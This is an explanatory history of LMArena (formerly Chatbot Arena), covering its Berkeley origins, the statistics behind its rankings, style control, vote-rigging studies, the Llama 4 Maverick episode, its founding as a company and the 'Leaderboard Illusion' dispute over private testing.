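# LMArena and its founders: from Chatbot Arena at Berkeley to an AI evaluation company

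## The Berkeley research project and how its ranking works, 2023 to early 2024

Arena is a public website where anyone can ask two unnamed AI models a question, read both answers and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, and companies such as OpenAI and Google watch the ranking closely. The site was called Chatbot Arena for its first year and a half. It grew out of another project, in which students at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities built their own chatbot.

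### Vicuna and the trouble with grading chatbots

The students started from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers in early 2023. LLaMA could continue a text, but nobody had trained it to hold a conversation. The students collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the site ShareGPT and trained LLaMA further on them. They released the result, Vicuna-13B, on 30 March 2023. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training at around $300.

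The group worked under the name LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems Organization. By its own account, LMSYS began as a collaboration among Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. It partnered on the Arena with Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, which works on cloud computing and AI systems under the professor Ion Stoica.

The team then had to show that Vicuna was any good. Its obvious rival was Alpaca, a chatbot that a Stanford group had built from the same Meta model. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the Berkeley students, later joked that the point was to prove "Berkeley is better than Stanford", as Quinn reports in *In The Arena*, a profile for the investment firm Felicis. The students had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write 80 questions and grade each chatbot's answers out of ten. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation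 "fun and non-scientific", noted that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics, and said that how to grade chatbots was an open research question.

The usual tool for comparing models was the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. But the questions can leak into the data companies use to train their models, and much of what people ask a chatbot has no correct answer. In a September 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *In the Arena*, Chiang gave the example of a request for help with an email. People find it hard to score a reply to such a request out of ten, but much easier to say which of two replies they prefer.

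The students added other models to Vicuna's existing demonstration website, then added a view that showed two models side by side, and finally hid the models' names and let visitors vote. Vote collection began on 24 April 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues announced the site on 3 May in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), with 4,700 votes and a table of nine downloadable models. The team's own Vicuna came first. The table did not yet include ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, so it was a poor guide to the wider market. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude a week later. By 22 May the site had 27,000 votes and GPT-4 was on top, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023).

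At this stage the Arena was partly a way to test automatic grading. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) returned to the idea of using GPT-4 as a grader, which could now be checked against human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, so the automatic judge might have replaced the voters. Traffic fell after the launch, and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who later co-founded the company, said the site for a while "did not look promising".

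### Who started it, and who founded the company

The Arena's launch team and the company's founders only partly overlap. The launch announcement has six authors: Lianmin Zheng, Ying Sheng, Chiang, Hao Zhang, Joseph Gonzalez and Stoica. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that Zheng and Sheng, the first two listed, had created LMSYS. The June paper lists Zheng, Chiang and Sheng as joint first authors, followed by Siyuan Zhuang, Zhanghao Wu, Dacheng Li and others. Angelopoulos is on neither list. He said he joined "a couple months in" to work on the statistics. His doctoral adviser, the Berkeley statistician Michael I. Jordan, had put him in touch with Chiang and Stoica.

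Accounts from the company's side tend to condense this history. In a profile published by Felicis, an investor in the company, Quinn credits Chiang and Angelopoulos with creating the site. The 2023 bylines do not support that version. It fits better with events after the spring of 2024, when most of the students went back to their own research and these two stayed. In 2025 LMArena listed Chiang and Angelopoulos as leads, Zheng and Sheng among the contributors, and Stoica, Gonzalez and Zhang among the advisers. Zheng and Sheng had moved on to SGLang, another LMSYS project. A 2026 SGLang conference programme lists Sheng as chief executive of RadixArk and Zheng as an employee of Meta, whose models the Arena ranks.

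Chiang's background is in computer systems. According to his CV, he earned a master's degree from National Taiwan University, with a thesis on training large neural networks that work on graphs, and began a doctorate at Berkeley under Stoica in August 2020. At Berkeley he worked on SkyPilot, a broker that places AI jobs with whichever cloud service suits them. The Vicuna team used it to cut the training bill from about $1,000 to $300.

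Angelopoulos studied electrical engineering at Stanford and earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Jordan and Jitendra Malik, according to Endeavor Greece's *Anastasios Angelopoulos*. His main subject was conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's single guess into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. The method doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. Building a leaderboard also involves deciding how much one can honestly claim from noisy evidence.

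Stoica, the adviser, was the only one of the three who had founded companies before. USENIX's *Ion Stoica* lists Conviva (2006), Databricks (2013) and Anyscale (2019), along with research on Apache Spark and Ray, two widely used systems for spreading computation across many machines. When the project became a company in April 2025, Angelopoulos became chief executive, Chiang chief technology officer and Stoica chairman.

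### One battle

A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt. The site doesn't suggest prompts, so visitors ask whatever they want. The site picks two models, sends both the same prompt and shows the answers side by side under neutral labels. The visitor can vote for either one, call a tie, mark both as bad, or continue the conversation with both models until they can pick a winner. Conversations up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

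The ranking uses only votes that people cast while the models' names were hidden. A visitor could identify a model by asking who made it, so the team filters out conversations that mention names such as GPT, Claude or OpenAI. The team also runs prompts through an OpenAI moderation tool, which flagged about 3% of them as unsafe.

Under the policy that LMSYS (2024) set out in March of that year, the team added a model to the public ranking only after its rating had settled, and only if outsiders could download it, reach it through a programming interface or use it as a public service. Providers could also test unreleased models under a false name and receive the results privately. LMSYS said the site was funded entirely by gifts of money, cloud credits and model access, with "no strings attached". The team thanked Google and Microsoft among its supporters that month, so at least one provider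 near the top of the ranking was also helping to fund it.

### From votes to scores

Votes on pairs do not by themselves give a ranking. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and many of them will have met only a few times. The team needed one number per model, and took its first method from chess. In the Elo system each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

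P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1,200 points and B has 1,100. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The chance that A wins is then 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%. Only the gap between the ratings matters, so adding 500 points to every model would not change any prediction.

After each game, Elo adds K × (S − E) to a player's rating, where S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the expected result and K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. Unexpected results therefore change ratings more. With K at 10, the favourite in the example gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat. Recent games also count for more than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline.

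Elo suited the Arena badly because the same votes in a different order gave different ratings, and the team saw the ratings fluctuate. As a stopgap, it shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the resulting ratings, which steadied the scores but left the error margins too wide. In December 2023 the team switched methods and gave its reasons in an update, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The Arena holds the complete record of every battle in one place, so it doesn't need a rule that can be applied game by game, as chess does for players around the world. A finished language model is also expected to perform the same from week to week, unlike a chess player.

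Both facts favor the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It uses the same formula for the chance of a win but treats each competitor's strength as fixed. The computer uses all the votes at once to find the scores that make the recorded results most probable, instead of updating the scores after every battle, so the order of the votes no longer matters. If A and B were the only two models and A had won 64 battles out of 100, A would score 100 points higher than B. With many models, the scores are a compromise, because each one has to fit all of that model's results. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win for each side.

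The method can also compare models that have never been matched against each other. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.78 to 1, and odds multiply along a chain. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the odds of A beating C are 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to 1. That is a 76% chance of winning, the same as for any 200-point lead. This holds only if one number can capture a model's strength. A model that wins on poetry and loses on code gets a single score somewhere in between, and that score depends on the mix of questions.

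### What the scores take for granted

The first assumption behind the scores is that conditions stay the same, and the team ran into trouble with this as soon as it made the switch. OpenAI had replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in June 2023, and the Arena had been pooling the votes for both. Once LMSYS separated them, the older version scored 1,201 and the newer one 1,152. By the formula, people would prefer the older one about 57% of the time. This seemed to support users' complaints that GPT-4 had got worse, but the team saw other possible explanations. The visitors or their questions might have changed over the summer, or the old version might have gained from never having faced the newer competition. The fitted scores don't show which explanation is right. The team put the old version back into battles, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which counts against the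 idea that it had only met easier opponents.

A model's score can also depend on which opponents it faces, because the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation. If the formula were exactly true, uneven pairing would only make some scores less certain than others. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's main statistical paper, corrects for uneven pairing by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability with which the site had picked that pair. A pair that came up twice as often as another then counts no more in the total. This method requires every pair to have some chance of coming up.

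The ranking applies no such weighting to voters. The team expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and Chiang put the share of coding questions at 20 to 30%. Angelopoulos claimed only that "We represent the people that come and vote."

Finally, the battles have to link all the models together. If ten models only ever faced each other, and ten others did the same, one could add 300 points to every model in one group without making any recorded result less likely, so the votes couldn't show how the groups compare. A few battles between the groups would make a comparison possible, but an uncertain one. This matters when models leave the site and new ones arrive that never face them. In 2025, "The Leaderboard Illusion" charged that the platform had broken these conditions in practice.

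### The March 2024 paper

By January 2024 the Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models. Roughly 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Chiang and colleagues used this data to test whether the crowd's questions and votes were good enough to rank models, and presented the work that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

To see what people asked about, the researchers used software to group the prompts by meaning. It found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts. So no single topic dominates the ranking, though the clustering doesn't show whether the mix resembles what people ask chatbots elsewhere.

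They then checked whether the prompts could separate a strong model from a weaker one by comparing GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b on 30 sample prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. The pattern is plausible, and it means easy questions make differences between models harder to detect. However, the judge in this test was GPT-4-Turbo, not a human. The same group had found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, but it had too little data to call this a bias.

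The most important check was on the votes themselves. The team drew 160 battles at random between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They looked up the facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd agrees with expert 1 | Crowd agrees with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate: crowd | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate: experts |
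|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that visitors' votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the crowd's shortfall against the experts to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The agreement figures support this conclusion less than they appear to, because the matches were lopsided. If the crowd picks GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and an expert picks it 89% of the time, they will agree on about 75% of battles by chance, by a rough estimate that ignores ties. The measured agreement with the first expert on the Llama battles was 73%. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, agreement exceeded chance by about 7 points with one expert and 12 with the other.

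The test does support the order of the models. The crowd and the experts both put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead each time, though the crowd gave it a smaller lead. Careless votes would have that effect, since they pull every result towards 50%. The paper has no such test for two models of nearly equal strength, as those at the top of the table usually are.

To rank models with close scores, the paper gives each score a confidence interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so two models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. The formula for the intervals remains valid in large samples even when real win rates depart from the Bradley–Terry curve. The intervals account for random variation in the votes, but not for bias from an unrepresentative group of voters.

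They also don't cover deliberately skewed or senseless votes. To catch these, the team built a detector that compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The team tested it on 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the detector flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 it should have caught. The team called this only a first step.

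The paper's last proposal is a rule for choosing which pairs of models to show. The site first matched models that the team expected to be close, then paired models at random, and later favoured close pairs again. Under the new rule, a pair's chance of being shown is proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about its result. That reduction shrinks quickly as votes accumulate, so a pair with 10 votes would come up about 30 times as often as a pair with 100 votes and equally variable results. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the new rule to estimate the win rates between pairs to the same precision (6,800 against 4,400). The saving was much smaller for the leaderboard scores, which needed 17,200 votes under random pairing and 16,400 under the rule.

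## Growing influence and the founding of the company, 2024 to May 2025

In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 replaced GPT-4 in first place on Chatbot Arena, where OpenAI had led since the previous May. The Peak reported the change in *Benchmarks are the latest frontier of AI hype* and gave a count of 477,000 votes on 75 models. By September more than a million people had voted. The hosts of Latent Space said leading developers were citing their Arena scores ahead of their results on academic benchmarks.

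One reason was that the older tests no longer separated the best models. Google and OpenAI both claimed scores above 90% on MMLU, a widely used exam then four years old, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2024) reposted. An Arena score has no maximum, because it only measures how often a model beats the others. Angelopoulos gave the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Before then, the top models had scored so closely that some people thought the Arena had reached its limit too, but o1 opened a large lead on technical questions. Chiang also credited luck and timing, since the companies were competing hard and the site let them compete publicly for first place.

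Visitors came because they could use the models for free. Many only chatted with one model and never voted. The team kept the single-model chat because some of those visitors would go on to try a battle. Gifts and grants covered the cost. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google's data science site Kaggle and the cloud company Together among the early backers. Angelopoulos later added Sequoia, another venture capital firm, to that list.

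On 20 September 2024 the project moved from LMSYS's website to its own, lmarena.ai, and took the name LMArena. LMSYS said in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the move would give the platform "more independence" and room to grow, while LMSYS carried on as an incubator for other research. The team also planned to expand from chat into coding and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. That November it introduced Copilot Arena, for coding assistants, followed soon afterwards by WebDev Arena, for building web applications.

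### Unreleased models under code names

The March 2024 policy let providers test unreleased models under false names. According to Quinn, OpenAI researchers brought the team a "mystery model" that spring, an early version of "ChatGPT 4". But GPT-4 had come out before the Arena existed, so the model was almost certainly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. Angelopoulos said that traffic then grew about tenfold and that many of the new visitors stayed. Chiang took the test as a sign that the big laboratories cared about the leaderboard and that it had become more than a research project.

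Providers continued to test unreleased models under code names after the company's founding. In August 2025 visitors were voting on an unidentified image generator called Nano Banana, which turned out to be Google's, and the code name became better known than the official name. Providers get feedback from thousands of visitors before a launch, in exchange for letting them use unreleased models for free.

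Some people suspected that providers were using these tests to get a better score. A Latent Space host raised this with the founders in September 2024, describing a company that enters five anonymous versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest. Angelopoulos agreed that this creates a bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Chance affects every score, and it has probably raised the highest of several.

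He gave two reasons not to worry. First, the effect is small with only five versions. A rough calculation supports this. If five versions are equally good and the random error in each score is typically 5 points, the best-looking one will score about 6 points too high on average. The team could have allowed for this by using 99% intervals instead of 95% intervals for five versions, but it had not. Second, voting continues after the launch, and the new votes eventually outnumber the old ones, so a lucky score drifts back down.

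Both arguments deal only with luck. If the five versions really differ, the provider also learns which kind of answer the site's visitors prefer, and later votes will reflect the same preference rather than correct for it. The score also drifts only after the launch, when the company has already advertised it. The figure of five came from the host, and "The Leaderboard Illusion" later counted 27 private variants from Meta alone before one release.

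### Style control

A related doubt was whether people were voting for better answers or better-looking ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. On the Arena, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top in the summer of 2024, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected.

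In August 2024 the team tried to separate the two influences. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The ordinary method explains each vote by the difference in strength between two models. The new one has an extra term:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (weight × style difference)

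For length, the style difference starts from this fraction, which the team then rescales:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, though both gaps are 20 tokens. The team built the same kind of measure for the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It then estimated the model strengths and the style weights together. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length weight accounts for that advantage, so it no longer raises the models' estimated strengths.

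Length had by far the largest effect, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the differences were rescaled in the usual way, so that one unit is one standard deviation, an answer one unit longer beats an otherwise equal opponent about 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on the Arena's scale, often more than the gap between neighbouring models near the top.

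LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the ranks before and after the correction. These are some of the models that it moved, along with the leader, which stayed where it was:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
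| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The correction supported the complaints about GPT-4o-mini and Claude. Grok-2-mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell the most, dropping 12 places. In a separate ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it ended up back in sixth place in the overall ranking.

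The weight for each column can depend on which other columns are included. When the team left out length, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list weight picked up some of the effect of length. The team acknowledged that the same problem affects the whole method. A model that works through a problem step by step will write a longer answer and may also be right more often, so correcting for length could take away credit it had earned. The team hoped to run randomized trials, which could settle how much of the effect comes from style itself.

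Style control was at first an optional view. When asked in September 2024 why it wasn't the default, Angelopoulos said that would introduce the team's own opinion about what should count, and he suggested a community poll. The host replied, "No opinion is an opinion." The host had a point, since the ordinary ranking also reflects a choice to count whatever sways a voter. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone, after the team noticed that newer models had become more expressive.

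### Rigged votes and Llama 4 Maverick

Style control assumes that voters are sincere. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who uses software to recognize the hidden models by their writing. In the simulation, a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Rigging votes in battles between other models also helped, because the Bradley–Terry calculation links all the scores. One model climbed 15 places in a simulation with up to about 27,000 new votes.

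The team had already been working on the problem. All three of the company's founders co-wrote a similar study that month, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025). In this study, the attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared, which made the attack slow. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took about 3,100 votes, but the attacker had to send about 206,000 prompts to cast them. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and the team was adding logins and further checks. The team said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

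A provider can also climb the ranking without fake votes, by building a model that voters like. Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the version with that score, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download. Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality". Users soon noticed that the released version did not give the lively, emoji-filled answers they had seen in battles.

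LMArena responded within days in a statement that Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced on 8 April. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that outsiders could read the answers, and promised to add the released version to the site. It also said it was changing its leaderboard policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. From then on it would score only the unmodified Maverick, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

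The released model did much worse, placing below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, some of which had been out for many months. According to AINews, Meta told TechCrunch that the experimental version was optimized for chat and "also performs well on LM Arena", and that the company looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the released model.

Meta had not entirely hidden the difference, since it had put "experimental" in the model's name. LMArena also left its own part in the affair out of its statement. Its policy since March 2024 had been to rank only models that the public could use, but it had published the score of one that the public apparently could not. Voters preferred the chattier model, and the ranking recorded that preference accurately.

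### Why a company

The team announced on 17 April 2025, less than two weeks after the Llama 4 release, that it was starting a company, legally named Arena Intelligence Inc. LMArena said that some members had recently graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the site, and that a company would give them the resources to improve it. They had a backlog of bugs to fix and wanted to add logins and saved conversations. They hadn't settled on a business model, but they knew that AI developers wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services", and they expected other businesses that depend on AI to want them too.

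Angelopoulos was blunter in later interviews. He told Quinn that without a company the project would have been "resource-starved" and would probably not have survived. In a December 2025 interview, Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), he said that he and Chiang had considered staying academic or forming a nonprofit but concluded that neither would bring in enough money. The site was expensive to run because it paid for every answer its visitors received, with only the standard discounts for large customers. They didn't try forming a nonprofit, so it is hard to know whether one could have raised the money.

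According to the same interview, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was involved well before the announcement. He had found the pair at Berkeley, given them grants and set up a legal entity for them before they had committed to a business, and he told them they could walk away at any time. Angelopoulos called this a "very aggressive" investment move, because the firm could have ended up with nothing.

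The announcement promised, "Our leaderboard will never be biased towards (or against) any provider". The founders said neutrality was essential to the business and also a personal motive for starting it. Neutrality made commercial sense, since a ranking loses its value if people believe it is for sale. But the company expected to earn money from the providers it ranked. The academic project had also depended on those providers for gifts and credits, so becoming a business mostly changed the form of an existing conflict of interest.

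On 21 May the company announced that it had raised $100 million in a seed round, a start-up's first large investment. Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the round, and Lightspeed, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins and others joined. It valued the company at $600 million, according to Bloomberg figures in SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025). The founders promised to keep the site open to everyone and to publish their evaluation methods and their rules for choosing which models appear in battles. In LMArena's announcement of the round, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed called the record of votes "one of the most valuable data assets in AI". Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, listed "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's main challenges.

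### What the founders thought evaluation should be

A week after the funding news, the three founders discussed their plans with Midha in a podcast, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025). They argued that tests written by experts were no longer enough, and that it was better to let millions of people try models and vote on them. They compared this to software development, where teams run automatic tests every time they change their code. The founders wanted AI developers to test each new version of a model on real users just as routinely.

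They argued for fresh data because leaks had weakened fixed benchmarks. Visitors to the Arena bring new questions every day, so there is no fixed set of answers to learn. Angelopoulos later described the goal as a benchmark that is "constantly fresh" and so can't suffer from overfitting, where a model does well on a test without getting better at the underlying task. Maverick is a counterexample to the claim that fresh questions rule out overfitting. New questions stop a developer from memorizing answers, but voters' tastes change slowly, and a developer can train a model to suit them without seeing the questions in advance.

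The founders defended subjective data with their original reason for asking people to vote, which was that many requests have no correct answer. Angelopoulos had argued in 2024 that one could build an excellent test of historical facts, and 50 more tests for other skills, and still miss much of what makes an answer useful. People also disagree about what is useful, so the founders wanted personal leaderboards, and even a separate one for each prompt. The team had already built Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which predicts how models would rank on a particular prompt. This addresses a weakness of the single score, which averages a model's results on poetry with its results on code.

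Midha wanted to take the method further, and wrote of AI reliable enough for hospitals to trust its diagnoses and courts to trust its analysis. Votes are weaker evidence in those fields because readers may like a diagnosis that is wrong, and the team had found in its own 2024 study that visitors sometimes missed factual errors. In the September 2024 interview, Angelopoulos had said that for less subjective tasks, preference was "not the only signal that you would want to measure", and that he hoped to let visitors run the code that models wrote before they voted on it.

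## The Leaderboard Illusion and the founders' reply, April 2025 onward

On 29 April 2025, twelve days after the founders announced their company, 13 researchers posted *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study that accused the platform of favouring a few large providers. They argued that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, that these companies received most of the data from battles, and that the site had quietly retired most of the models it ranked.

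The critics had an interest in the outcome, as the founders did. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, or at its non-profit arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere's newest model ranked 19th on the leaderboard at the time. The other five worked at universities or at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

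The study grew out of Cohere's experience as a provider. In October 2024 its researchers submitted an open-weight model, Aya Expanse, and they thought it was appearing in too few battles. They wrote to the organizers in November and learned from the exchange that some providers were testing several private variants at once. The organizers published a fuller policy in December, but the researchers still saw uneven sampling and began to collect evidence. They described this history in the paper and sent the organizers their recommendations before publishing it.

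"The Leaderboard Illusion" drew on data covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most came from records the platform had released, which left out battles with private variants. To find those variants, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are estimates. Cohere Labs corrected its figures for Google soon after publication.

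### Private testing

The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for models that can read images. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers concluded that only some providers knew they could test variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but adds that the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second.

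The founders denied any favouritism. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. They also said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* quotes an earlier company statement on X, saying that a provider that submits fewer tests than a rival has not been treated unfairly.

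LMArena's public policy did allow private testing. But the founders also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers could test multiple variants, so the old one was presumably unclear on this point. An unclear rule favours companies already in regular contact with the organizers. Private testing was also common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

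To see what a provider could gain, Cohere entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice in March 2025 without telling the organizers that the entries were identical. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the error margins, which it gave as 27 points for one copy and about 20 for the other. With margins that wide, two identical models would score this far apart about a third of the time. The gap is therefore ordinary noise, but it shows that noise can move a model several places in the ranking.

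The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, even though the error ranges overlap here too. If the margins were about as wide as for the smaller model, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

The most widely reported number, that the best of ten variants scores about 100 points above the average, came from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of several variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and recorded the highest. LMArena replied, correctly, that the result depends on the width of the curve, which the researchers had chosen themselves. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. The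 researchers had no access to the final scores of the real private variants, so they could not check how widely those scores varied.

### How much luck can add

LMArena estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. A rough calculation, which comes from neither side, gives a similar result.

Suppose a provider enters 50 identical copies of a model. Each copy gets 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength whose scores are already known, and there are no ties. Each copy should win half its battles, with a typical chance error of:

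√(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0091, or 0.91 percentage points

Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of Arena score, so the standard error of each score is about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value:

2.25 × 6.3 ≈ 14 points

After the release, new votes arrive that played no part in the choice. If the site pools 2,000 of them with the original 3,000, the old votes make up three fifths of the total, and the expected excess falls to:

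14 × 3,000 / 5,000 ≈ 9 points

After 27,000 new votes, the bias from luck would be less than 2 points. The founders were right that luck adds far less than 100 points and that the effect fades, but even a 17-point gap can span four other models, as it did with the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B. LMArena could remove the bias entirely by scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release.

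### Choosing among models that really differ

More votes will not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. According to The Decoder, LMArena itself objected that its critics treated all variants as equally strong when in practice they differ. In its longer reply, the company argued that helping providers find their best model "is a good thing" because users then get a better one.

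Singh and colleagues saw the same process as a distortion. A developer usually finishes with several candidates that have different strengths and weaknesses, and can choose which one to release based on a clear lead on the Arena. The researchers simulated two families of models, with family B slightly better on average. Family A still ranked higher when its provider could test many variants and family B's provider could enter only one.

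Whether this counts as bias depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it measures how much the Arena's visitors like a particular model, there is nothing wrong with it. But many readers use the ranking to judge which company builds the best models, or how well a model will work for them, and for those purposes the number of variants a company tested matters. A company that picks the highest-scoring of 27 variants has picked the one the Arena's visitors like most, and another might have been better for other users. The case of Llama 4 Maverick had just shown how much the preferences of the Arena's visitors can differ from what suits other users.

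LMArena said on X that its policy kept providers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it published a score only for the model they released. Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought this avoided the issue, since a provider can look at the scores of all its variants first and then release the one that scored highest. He wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and the scores of the ones it dropped. Providers could then go on choosing while readers judged the result for themselves. LMArena's longer reply defended selection but did not offer to publish the counts or the scores.

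Willison doubted the ranking because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, ranked only 20th. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, also had doubts after a Gemini model he found unimpressive took first place by a wide margin. Their doubts are weak evidence about private testing, since two experienced users can easily have different tastes from the crowd.

### Who gets the data

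A battle also gives the provider a real user's question. Companies that run their own models see every prompt the site sends them, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data, OpenAI 20.4%, and the 83 open-weight models together 29.7%.

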